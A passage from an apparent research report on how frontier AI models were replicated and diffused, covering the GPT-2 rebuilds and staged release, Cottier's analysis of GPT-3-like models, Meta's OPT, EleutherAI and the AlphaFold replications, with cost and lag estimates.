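Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and he blamed the shortfall on differences in the training setup. OpenAI's paper left him unsure about the learning-rate schedule and about dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training. He guessed how OpenAI joined its texts together, and used a different optimiser because the usual one needed too much memory. Like Collins's laser builders, he lacked details that the published account left out. Leahy believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix, so a second attempt might have come much closer to GPT-2.

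On 13 June Leahy decided not to release the model. An hour's conversation with OpenAI researchers had not persuaded him, but he changed his mind after a researcher at another institute argued that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous and that the field needed a habit of respecting safety concerns before then. He also thought that others could save computing time by starting from his model, and that releasing it would undermine his message. The decision withheld little of value, because the model was weak and he had already published his code. He had also released a smaller model that was still slightly larger than the biggest GPT-2 then public.

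### OpenGPT-2

In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University released a model the same size as the full GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience of language modelling and that the computing, which Google again provided, was worth about $50,000. OpenAI had by then released versions of GPT-2 only up to 774 million parameters.

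They had to replace the missing dataset as well. Starting from a public archive of Reddit posts, they:

- collected links with more than three upvotes, and dropped those to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text
- removed Wikipedia, because several tests use it
- extracted the text and kept only pages in English
- deleted near-duplicates, which they found by comparing documents' five-word sequences
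- discarded documents shorter than 128 tokens.

They published the result as OpenWebText. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and they could not reach the GPT-2 team to ask. They still reported "similar perplexities over most datasets". By their account, OpenGPT-2 reproduced most of GPT-2's results after training on different text.

The students succeeded where Leahy had failed, probably because they had working code to adapt as well as the paper. The code came from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and they kept its settings, which had already worked at this scale, almost unchanged. They also converted their text into tokens with the encoder OpenAI had released alongside the small models. The six-month lag therefore measures how fast outsiders could rebuild GPT-2 with help from a third group's code, which is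 probably faster than they could have done it from OpenAI's description.

### Other large models that year

Other developers had privately matched GPT-2 before the Brown release. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, though none had yet released a full-size version. Grover had appeared in May, and its developers initially withheld the larger versions. NVIDIA trained Megatron-LM, a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. Salesforce released CTRL, a large model that users could steer towards a particular style or subject, with an analysis of its social effects.

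Several groups could therefore have ended OpenAI's monopoly earlier but chose not to. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, decided against releasing some of its own, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its model as small as the public GPT-2 models. But one willing group was enough to make a full-sized model public, even if all the others held back.

The 2019 record does not show how long these developers would have needed if OpenAI had stayed silent. The known rebuilds all came after the announcement, and the Munich and Brown students worked directly from the paper. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that before the announcement OpenAI was unsure whether, or how quickly, other laboratories would develop similar systems. Even afterwards, it was largely unable to find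 out how far the replication efforts had got.

### Why OpenAI released the full model

The rebuilds affected OpenAI's decisions, but the company did not present them as the main reason for the final release. Their influence is clearest in May, when OpenAI said that many actors could already train something like the 355-million-parameter model and that this had informed its choice of what to release. In November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated actors could replicate the results whatever OpenAI did. Yet the reasons they gave for OpenAI's confidence in releasing the full model were beneficial uses, little evidence of planned misuse, research on detection and bias, and other developers' caution.

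In its post on the final release, OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, but said it had kept to its original schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The rebuilds probably made the decision to release easier, by reducing what OpenAI could gain from waiting. If they had been decisive, OpenAI would probably have released the model soon after the Brown students released theirs, instead of more than two months later.

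OpenAI had found people discussing misuse but no clear case of it. Its staff and partners monitored public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. They found a few explicit plans for misuse but no clear sharing of malicious code, and discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to have little technical skill, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had attracted them. The monitoring could not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals, who don't plan on public forums, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

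OpenAI's partners studied how the models could be misused. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories out of 10. Stories from the 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, those from the 774-million-parameter model 6.72, and those from the largest model 6.91. Because the largest model scored only 0.19 higher than the 774-million-parameter one, which was already public, OpenAI concluded that releasing it would add little risk.

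The results on detection were less reassuring. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model about 95 per cent of the time, but OpenAI had said in August that a practical system would probably need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of both the machine-written and the human posts. It catches 95 machine-written posts but also flags 495 human ones, so about five in six of the posts it flags are human. OpenAI released the model anyway, and recommended combining such detectors with human judgement and other signals, such as how fast an account posts.

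### Was the delay futile?

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and that two beginners had shown it was not. They also argued that many others could therefore replicate it, and that defenders needed large models to detect generated text. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Brown rebuild as proof that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done the same.

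OpenAI aimed only to delay wide access, and it did so for about six months, judging by when anyone could download a model of this size. The rebuild is convincing evidence that withholding the weights could not keep the capability contained, but OpenAI had not claimed that it could. The delay mainly affected people who could not train their own model, because a government or a large company could easily supply the $50,000 of computing and the skill to use it. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, these were the people who stood to gain most from published weights. OpenAI's monitors found talk of misuse among them but no capacity to act on it, so the delay probably prevented little harm. This is a stronger objection to withholding GPT-2 than the speed of the rebuild, though OpenAI could hardly have known it in February.

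Defenders of the delay can point to the research on credibility, extremist use and detection, but partners had access to the full model under agreements and could have done much of this work even if OpenAI had released the model to everyone at once. Because of the delay, some results arrived before everyone had the model, and OpenAI could take them into account at each step.

The precedent had a more lasting effect. The Grover team and Hugging Face took a similar approach within months. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release despite the debate over GPT-2. It also describes how the method failed in 2022, when Stability AI began to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a version that ran on its own servers, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later. In 2026 Anthropic also withheld a model,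 giving Claude Mythos Preview only a restricted release.

Jack Clark, one of the people behind the original decision, reflected on it five years later. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) summarizes his lesson as partly a warning against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. Clark still supported OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically. With such monitoring, OpenAI would at least have known how close its rivals were.

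### The falling cost of a GPT-2

In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000, based on 32 TPUs running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. That is close to the Brown students' $50,000. In 2024 he trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20, as Willison (2024) reported. With nanochat, his small open-source program for training a chatbot, matching the full-sized model's performance now costs almost as little.

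| Date | System | Hardware and time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Original GPT-2 | 32 TPUs, 168 hours | $43,000 |
| October 2025 | nanochat at launch | 8 Nvidia H100 GPUs, 12 hours | $290 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 GPUs, 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 GPUs, 1.65 hours | $40 |

The launch figure comes from Willison (2025), who gave the rental price of the eight GPUs as about $24 an hour. The March time is the last record listed by RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories, and Apidog, a software company, gives the same time. Both report nanochat's leaderboard second-hand. The $40 figure is based on the assumption that the rental price had not changed.

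From 2019 to January 2026, the cost of training a model at GPT-2's level fell by a factor of about 600, or about 2.5 per year. The number of chip-hours fell from 5,376 to about 24, a factor of 221, and the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to $3. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy's account of the January result, credits better chips, software, algorithms and training data. By March, the total reduction since 2019 was more than 1,000-fold. AI agents contributed to some of the recent gains. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, cites speed-ups to nanochat from a project called autoresearch as an example of autonomous AI research.

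These runs match GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, a combination of 22 language benchmarks, but they do not reproduce the model, because nanochat uses a different optimiser, a modified design and better text. The price also leaves out the years of research behind those improvements. Falling costs did little to shorten OpenAI's lead in 2019. At 2.5 times a year, the cost of a training run would only have halved during the nine months of staged release. Both student teams had free computing anyway, and working code helped them more than cheaper chips would have.

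## GPT-3, 2020 to 2022: who caught up and how

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Given a few examples of a task in its prompt, GPT-3 could sometimes match systems trained specifically for that task. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020 but released no weights, not even for a smaller version. Instead, it sold access through an online service, and VentureBeat reported that the company also licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft.

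Two students had rebuilt GPT-2 within six months, using about $50,000 worth of free computing. GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train, so its spread shows how long a lead can last when the method is largely public but few groups can afford to use it.

### Cottier's nine models

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier completed for Rethink Priorities in December 2022, is the most detailed account of how GPT-3 spread. Cottier called a model GPT-3-like if it was dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every word, and if its developer used at least 10²³ operations to train it to predict the next word. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. The definition doesn't include quality, so a model could qualify and still be worse than GPT-3.

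Cottier searched for models up to September 2022 and found 13 that met his definition. He studied nine models closely, including GPT-3. Two of the nine, the Chinese PanGu-alpha and the open GPT-NeoX-20B, did not meet the definition, but he thought they helped show who could get close. He worked mainly from published papers and consulted about 30 experts, 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. He warns that his database is incomplete and does not always use the most reliable sources. Many of his figures are best guesses that could be wrong by a factor of several. The ranges in brackets below are his 90 per cent intervals.

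He measures his two main lags from GPT-3's publication. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after 7 months. Meta published OPT-175B, the first completed attempt to replicate GPT-3, after 23 months. The table lists these and some other main models.

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Announced | Training operations (× 10²³) | Access in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | about October 2019 | May 2020 | 3.1 | Paid service |
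| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | 5.8 | None for the public |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | about June 2021 | August 2021 | about 3 | Service with a free tier |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | about July 2021 | October 2021 | 3.5 | Service |
| PaLM | Google | about November 2021 | April 2022 | about 25 | None for the public |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Anyone can download it |
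| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | about 3 | Approved researchers |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | July 2022 | about 4 | Anyone can download it |

The figures marked "about" in the operations column are estimated with a standard formula, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

The two headline lags have different end points. The 7-month lag ends when DeepMind finished training Gopher, whereas the 23-month lag ends when OPT was published. Measured to the end of training, the lags are 7 months for Gopher and about 20 for OPT. If both are measured to publication instead, they are about 18 and 23 months, which cuts DeepMind's lead over OPT from about 13 months to about 5. Naver, a South Korean internet company, was the first to announce a comparable model, HyperClova, a year after GPT-3, though Cottier was only 50 per cent confident that it was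 as powerful.

The 7-month figure is the relevant one for competition between leading laboratories. The 23-month figure understates the delay in public access, because Meta gave OPT's largest version only to researchers who applied and had a relevant publication. BLOOM, which anyone could download, came out 26 months after the GPT-3 paper. These delays are long compared with most of the gaps between open and closed models that researchers have measured since 2023.

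### Why most followers changed the recipe

Cottier distinguished several ways a group could obtain such a model. Replication, in his strict sense, means training a model from scratch with an identical design and getting within 2 per cent of the original's benchmark results. Incremental research means making a relatively small change to a known method and getting a comparable or better model. Open publication means the developer makes the model itself available. He also considered multiple discovery, but found little sign of it.

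All nine GPT-3-like models that he found between GPT-3 and OPT came from incremental research, so in this report's terms their developers matched GPT-3 without reproducing it. Gopher (280 billion parameters) and PaLM (540 billion) were larger than GPT-3. Jurassic-1-Jumbo had almost the same number of parameters as GPT-3 but a larger token vocabulary. HyperClova was built for Korean, and Inspur and Baidu built models for Chinese. For Chinchilla, DeepMind divided computing power differently between model size and training text.

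Most of the groups able to replicate GPT-3 had little reason to try. A company about to spend millions on a training run would rather build a model that is better than GPT-3, or one in its customers' language, than one that only matches it. Researchers also get more credit for a new result than for a copy. The small number of replications is therefore poor evidence that GPT-3 was hard to replicate.

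Meta and EleutherAI, the independent research collective that built GPT-NeoX-20B, were instead motivated by their objection to OpenAI's closed release and wanted outside researchers to have a model they could examine. Once Meta released OPT-175B, open publication became the main way such models spread, at least by the number of people reached. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people (200 to 3,000) were eligible to download OPT-175B, while the core teams whose size he could estimate had only 73 members in total. He knew of no leak or theft of a GPT-3-like model, though a successful theft might well have stayed secret.

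### Money, chips and engineers

Cottier estimated what it cost to build GPT-3 and then to copy it:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, with experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days |

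The final run became about seven times cheaper in two years, mainly because of better chips. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, which had a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. Meta used the A100, which had a peak speed of 312 trillion and cost about the same to rent. Meta also ran its chips at a reported 47 per cent of peak speed, against 21 per cent for OpenAI. Together, these two differences account for a factor of 5.6, most of the saving.

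To show how skill can replace money, Cottier used a simple formula for a project's total computing budget B:

B = K × Q × c × D / U

The cost of the computing is Q × c × K × D / U. Q is the number of operations in the final run, and c is the rental price per operation on a chip working at full speed. K is the total computing, including experiments and failed runs, divided by the computing in the final run. D is the fraction of the rental price that the group pays, and U is the fraction of full speed it achieves. For GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ operations on rented A100s, Q × c is about $820,000. An expert team with its own chips might have K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, and would need about $1 million. A less experienced team that rented chips at a discount might have K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, and would need about $8.6 million.

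Cottier concluded that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 on a budget of about $2 million. With about $10 million, four people could have done it if they had a combined two years of full-time experience training models with billions of parameters. He was 70 per cent confident that this was roughly right.

By then the price was about to fall again. In March 2022 DeepMind published the results behind Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Its formula predicts a model's error L from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

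L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the predicted error L is about 2.00. A model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens has the same predicted error but needs only 1.05 × 10²³ operations. Publishing one method therefore cut the computation needed for a GPT-3 equivalent by a factor of three, for anyone who could collect enough text.

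Cottier ranked access to computing as the biggest obstacle, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. He estimated that an average project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries (3 to 81 times). He acknowledged that this comparison understates the importance of skill, because a group may be unable to hire the right engineers at any ordinary salary. But the projects that fell short do seem to have lacked computing. PanGu-alpha had more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, possibly because the project's budget ran out.

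Data and algorithms were smaller obstacles. Cottier estimated that collecting GPT-3's raw training text cost only about $660,000, and every developer he studied published its model's design and main settings. EleutherAI copied many of its settings from the GPT-3 paper because it lacked the resources to search for its own. Cottier estimated that knowing all the settings saves 8 per cent (1 to 20 per cent) of the computing needed for a replication.

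Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, although it had plenty of computing power and engineering skill. Cottier thinks its researchers had not appreciated how useful such models would be or how predictably they improve with size. His ranking therefore applies to groups that wanted to build a GPT-3 but couldn't, rather than to the richest laboratories, which had the means but weren't convinced it was worth doing.

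### Meta's logbook

Meta's team published the logbook it kept while training OPT-175B, a rare day-by-day record of a large training run. The project lasted about 11 weeks, including 33 days of training. Hardware kept failing, and engineers had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines over two months. At times the model's error rose sharply instead of falling, and the team had to go back to an earlier saved copy and continue with a lower learning rate, which made each correction to the model smaller.

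The GPT-3 paper gave the model's design and settings but little guidance on how to train a model of that size. OpenAI had not released or explained the software that spread the training over thousands of chips, so other groups had to build their own. Much of the missing knowledge was tacit, like that of Collins's laser builders. One researcher told Cottier that a team needs specialists in this kind of training and enough computing power for several attempts, because the first will probably fail.

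However, a fuller paper from OpenAI would have helped Meta only a little. Many of the faults were in Meta's own machines, and Meta adapted its training code from Megatron-LM, an open-source program for training large models that Nvidia had already published. Cottier estimated that having OpenAI's training code would have saved Meta two weeks (range one to six weeks) and EleutherAI two months (range one to six months). Most of the 23 months passed before Meta's 78-day project began. The lag depended much more on when a company with enough chips decided to copy GPT-3 than on how long the copying took.

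### Did OPT really match GPT-3?

On the 14 benchmarks with results for both models, OPT-175B was about 2 per cent less accurate than GPT-3 on average. Cottier counted this as a successful replication, though it barely met his 2 per cent threshold. He admitted that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary. He had chosen it partly because Meta's paper described the two models as comparable, so his test relied to some extent on Meta's own judgement.

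Readers of the study objected that people who had used both OPT and GPT-3 found OPT much worse. One added that some users thought it worse even than GPT-NeoX-20B, which had about a ninth as many parameters. This impression could come partly from comparing OPT with the GPT-3 that OpenAI was selling in 2022, which was a different model from the one in the 2020 paper. But Cottier pointed out that Meta had used the original published scores where they existed, so the benchmarks compared OPT with the 2020 model. More likely, the benchmarks left out much of what users cared about.

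In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT and BLOOM very likely had significantly worse overall capability than GPT-3. He told a commenter that he probably wouldn't call OPT a successful replication if he were starting again. If OPT doesn't count, nobody is known to have replicated GPT-3 in the period he studied, and the lag to a true replication is at least 23 months, though the 7-month lag to Gopher is unaffected.

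### EleutherAI's smaller model

EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 with volunteers and donated computing. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, had made the weak copy of GPT-2 in 2019. VentureBeat reported that the group planned to release a model similar, though not identical, to GPT-3 as soon as August 2021, with its code and weights. In February 2022, the group released a model with 20 billion parameters. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) described it as the largest dense model of its kind with public weights, as far as they knew.

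Cottier recorded this as a failed replication and blamed a shortage of chips. He used the case as part of his evidence that computing power was the main obstacle.

The developers' accounts mostly support him. Sid Black, the model's main developer, told him that the group's founding goal was to replicate GPT-3, and that it probably could have done so with more chips from its sponsor, the cloud company CoreWeave. EleutherAI wrote on its project page that its code should scale to GPT-3's size and that it had run a 200-billion-parameter model for a single training step. Running one step shows that the software can handle a model that big, but a full training run repeats the step many thousands of times. Training GPT-3 took three to six times as many operations as training GPT-NeoX-20B, and the chips were in short supply.

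It is harder to judge whether EleutherAI also had the skill to train the full model. Black later put the chance that it did at 40 to 50 per cent. Cottier thought this too optimistic, since the group had never dealt with the problems of a training run that size.

### Late papers and unannounced models

OpenAI probably finished training GPT-3 around October 2019, and Cottier estimated that it could have published the paper four months earlier than it did. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 and published the paper a year later, about nine months after it could have been ready. Cottier thought both delays probably slowed diffusion significantly, though he did not estimate precisely by how much.

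Developers delayed publication at least partly out of caution. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper out of concern about speeding up progress towards very advanced AI, but he did not think the delay achieved much: "it's months, it doesn't really count". Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's weights, code and data to limit the spread of things that could do harm. Cottier supposes that the Gopher paper was late for the same reason.

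There is a fairly good case that the delay in publishing GPT-3 slowed other developers. No other developer announced a comparable model for a year after the paper, and several then did so within a few months. Most of these projects took well under a year, so they probably started in response to GPT-3. If OpenAI had published four months earlier, many of them would probably have started earlier too, though perhaps by less than four months, because they also needed chips that were only then becoming available.

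Gopher's delay probably mattered less. By early 2021 GPT-3 had shown that scale worked, and a second example would have added less than the first. The Gopher paper's detailed advice on training large models could have helped weaker teams, but AI21 Labs, Inspur, and a joint team from Microsoft and Nvidia all trained large models in mid-2021 without it. The delay did hide how quickly DeepMind had caught up, so anyone who looked only at public models in the summer of 2021 would have greatly overestimated OpenAI's lead.

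Other unannounced models may have existed, and commenters rightly objected that these could make the true lags shorter than the recorded ones. One commenter guessed that Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded, matched GPT-3 internally by about the middle of 2021. Its staff included people who had built GPT-3 and brought their tacit knowledge with them. But the 7-month lag already uses the date when Gopher was finished, a year before anyone outside knew about it, and Anthropic's supposed match would have come about six months after that date. The lag would be shorter only if some company had built such a model earlier in 2020 without announcing it. Unannounced models would have a larger effect on the count of groups that had caught up by 2022.

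### The effect of publicity

OpenAI worded the GPT-3 paper to avoid hype, and did not publish the blog post that usually accompanied its big results. For about six weeks, few people outside the field noticed. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2 per cent of their peak until 11 July 2020, then rose steeply and peaked in the week of 19 July, after early users of OpenAI's service posted demonstrations on Twitter. Many of these showed GPT-3 writing working software.

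Cottier ranked this publicity as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing and open-source training software. He argues more broadly that attention to a result matters as much as its publication. OpenAI had already published the main scientific idea behind GPT-3 in January 2020, in a paper on scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing grow. But nobody else is publicly known to have trained a model as large as GPT-3 before OpenAI announced its own.

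His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the work at both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Irving said that GPT-3 had given DeepMind "an organizational push". A researcher at another laboratory thought GPT-3 had moved others in this direction about a year earlier than they would have gone otherwise, because it hadn't been obvious to everyone that scale was the main ingredient. But Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering and wasn't surprised by it.

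This is good evidence that GPT-3's existence influenced other developers, but weak evidence that the July excitement did. The paper and the demonstrations came about seven weeks apart, and the models that followed took many months, so we can't tell from their dates which prompted them. Cottier could not separate the effects of the paper, the publicity and any inside knowledge. Search traffic also measures the general public's interest, while the people who decide on training runs at Google or DeepMind would have read the paper in May. Publicity seems more likely to have mattered for companies outside the leading group, which had to persuade managers or investors to spend millions on a language model.

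### How long without GPT-3?

Saying that a capability was inevitable implies little about when it would have arrived, as Turc's comment to Cottier shows. She said, "Somebody else would have inevitably reached the same scale," but she could not make an educated guess about when.

Cottier did make one. He estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months (5 to 17) earlier than an informed observer would have expected just before its publication. This is a weighted average of three estimates. Trends in the computing used for typical AI systems put a model of GPT-3's size about 25 months later. The same trends, adjusted for the most expensive systems, put it only 2 months later. The researcher who thought GPT-3 had moved others about a year early supplied a figure of 12 months. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is

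0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months.

The result depends heavily on the weights. Cottier considered the 2-month estimate the closest to what he wanted to measure, although its method was less rigorous. Using it alone would make GPT-3 look almost on schedule. The three estimates also span a wider range than his interval of 5 to 17 months, which he said should probably be wider.

He then estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on scaling laws and GPT-3, another developer would have needed six months (1 to 18) to discover the laws or build a model with GPT-3's capabilities. He based this on his estimate of how much GPT-3 had sped up DeepMind and Google. But to get the delay, the speed-up has to be added to the time those developers actually took. If Gopher arrived 7 months after the GPT-3 paper of May 2020, and would have taken 6 months longer without it, then it would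 have arrived 13 months after that date, or 8 to 25 months using his range. A smaller model as good as GPT-3 might have come sooner, from DeepMind or another developer.

DeepMind also had a head start when the GPT-3 paper appeared. Irving had joined from OpenAI in October 2019, having seen its approach from the inside, and he told Cottier that DeepMind began work on larger language models soon afterwards. DeepMind had been working towards a similar model for perhaps a year by the time it finished Gopher, so the 7-month lag doesn't show that a laboratory starting from the paper alone could surpass GPT-3 in 7 months.

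## AlphaFold: rebuilding a scientific model without its code

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Protein structure prediction means working out that shape from the order of the amino acids, instead of measuring it in experiments that can take years.

DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2's results in November 2020 with only an outline of the method, and released the paper and code the following July. It published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 with a detailed paper but no code. Outsiders tried to match both systems. They could check their predictions against measured structures, a firmer standard than Meta had when it judged its copy of GPT-3.

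### RoseTTAFold, built from a talk

Every two years, teams in a contest called CASP predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. The organisers of the 14th contest announced AlphaFold 2's success on 30 November 2020, as Winter reported in *DeepMind AI Speeds Up the Time to Determine Proteins’ Structures*. The next day DeepMind described the system in a 30-minute talk. The company promised a paper and software but said little else, according to *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, a Nature news report reprinted by Portside.

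David Baker's group at the University of Washington had come second. Minkyung Baek, a member of the group, recalled, "I felt like I lost my job at the time." But she also got ideas from the talk, and the group began trying to replicate the result.

Predictors of this kind start from a multiple sequence alignment, which lines up related proteins, often from many species. When two positions tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*, list five things DeepMind had revealed about AlphaFold 2:

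- It read the alignment itself, while earlier programs first reduced it to statistics.
- It used attention, so that amino acids far apart in the chain could influence each other directly.
- It passed information back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequence and one for a map of distances between amino acids.
- It refined the atoms' coordinates with a network that treats a molecule the same way whichever direction it faces.
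- DeepMind trained all the parts together, using the error in the final structure to correct every one of them.

The group tried many ways of combining these ideas. A two-track network did much better than the group's own CASP entry. The researchers then added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, which exchanged information with the other two throughout the calculation. As they understood it, AlphaFold 2 computed coordinates only after it had finished processing the sequence and the distances. The three-track version, RoseTTAFold, performed best of those they tested.

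RoseTTAFold clearly beat the CASP runner-up but was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. It also outperformed every other server in CAMEO, a continuous blind test, on 69 medium and hard proteins between 15 May and 19 June 2021.

The group's graphics processors had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so it trained on pieces totalling 260 amino acids. Baek and colleagues thought limited hardware, along with differences in design, might explain some of the remaining gap. Baek also told Nature that the laboratory had no deep-learning engineers. For a protein of under 400 amino acids, RoseTTAFold needed about 90 minutes to search databases and then 10 minutes on a single gaming card, whereas DeepMind had reported using several processors for days on one prediction.

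The group released RoseTTAFold in June 2021, so a near match took between six and seven months. Judging by the group's CASP entry, AlphaFold's closest rival was far behind before the talk. The attention mechanism and the type of network used for coordinates were already public, so the group might have found a similar design eventually. But such a large improvement in half a year suggests that the outline, or just the news that such accuracy was possible, saved the group a lot of time.

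### Did RoseTTAFold hasten DeepMind's release?

The AlphaFold 2 paper appeared in Nature on 15 July 2021, the same day Science published the RoseTTAFold paper. The timing alone does not show that an academic rival forced DeepMind to publish.

The first-hand accounts don't support the idea that RoseTTAFold brought DeepMind's release forward. DeepMind had promised the paper and software in December, before RoseTTAFold existed. On the day of the release, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Fortune (2021) that "we pledged to share our methods" and presented the code as a first step towards keeping that promise. Nature lists DeepMind's manuscript as received on 11 May, about a month before Baker's group released its model. In interviews with Nature, Baker and Baek described how DeepMind had affected their work, but did not claim to have brought its release forward.

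RoseTTAFold may still have affected the last few weeks before the AlphaFold paper came out. Nature first published an unedited version of the paper, which would fit a late hurry, but it does this for other important papers too. There is better evidence that AlphaFold influenced RoseTTAFold. Baker said academics were wondering how to keep working on a problem that somebody had solved without disclosing the solution, and his group responded by building its own.

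Once DeepMind released the code, many teams built on it. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that these teams presented their results at the next CASP in 2022, where AlphaFold 2 did better on average than RoseTTAFold. Publication therefore ended much of the independent work that might have shown how soon another team would have matched AlphaFold 2.

### What retraining AlphaFold 2 revealed

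DeepMind's release let others run AlphaFold 2 but did not include the code for training it. In 2022 a consortium of laboratories and technology companies released OpenFold, a trainable version developed by Mohammed AlQuraishi. The OpenFold team trained it from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

The team then retrained the model on much smaller and less varied sets of proteins. It remained surprisingly accurate, even when they removed nearly all examples of some common structural elements. They also examined predictions from partly trained versions and found that the model learned the spatial dimensions one after another. These experiments would have been impossible with only the finished weights.

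OpenFold's result suggests that AlphaFold 2's accuracy did not depend on a secret dataset or on tacit knowledge that only DeepMind had. But the OpenFold team had DeepMind's code for running the model, so it did not have to rebuild the system from a written description.

### AlphaFold 3 and Nature's waiver

AlphaFold 2 mainly predicted the structures of proteins. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind developed with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. Nature published the paper on 8 May 2024 without the code. Researchers could use the model only through a website, which at first allowed ten predictions a day, according to the GGR Newsletter. Isomorphic was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. DeepMind said the arrangement balanced access for research against its commercial interests, according to an extract from Nature on the website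 Human Progress.

Nature's policy required authors to make code available to readers "without undue qualifications". In a letter to the journal on 14 May, researchers objected that it had not enforced this rule. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reports that one signatory, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and, according to the letter, had not received the code "despite repeated requests". The trade magazine GEN reported more than 1,000 signatures. After about 500 people had signed, and before the organisers had sent the letter, AlphaFold 3's developers announced on X that they would release the model for academic use within six months.

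Nature defended its decision in an editorial on 22 May. It argued that publishing work from private companies promotes the sharing of knowledge, and that its policy lets editors decide whether authors must release all their code. An essay from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology replied that nobody can verify research without the tools, and that a post on X does not bind a company. The essay argued that the paper should have stayed a preprint until everything was ready.

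Both sides had a point. The paper made claims its readers could not test, a serious failing in a scientific journal. But it also described the method in depth, and a company facing a strict rule may choose to publish nothing, as Isomorphic later did with the method of its next system.

DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code almost exactly when it had promised to. Goddard (2024) announced the release to a software mailing list on 11 November, in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to apply. Drug companies still had no version they could use commercially.

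### The independent versions

By June 2024, several groups were trying to build fully accessible versions of AlphaFold3 (Callaway 2024, *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?*). The dates below are when each group published its first technical report, except for OpenFold3, where the date is its release.

| Model | Developer | Date | Licence | Result against AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Non-commercial | Behind on FoldBench |
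| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | October 2024 | Apache 2.0; the code was at first non-commercial | Behind on FoldBench and on unfamiliar antibodies |
| Boltz-1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | November 2024 | MIT | Level by its developers' account; behind on FoldBench and on unfamiliar antibodies |
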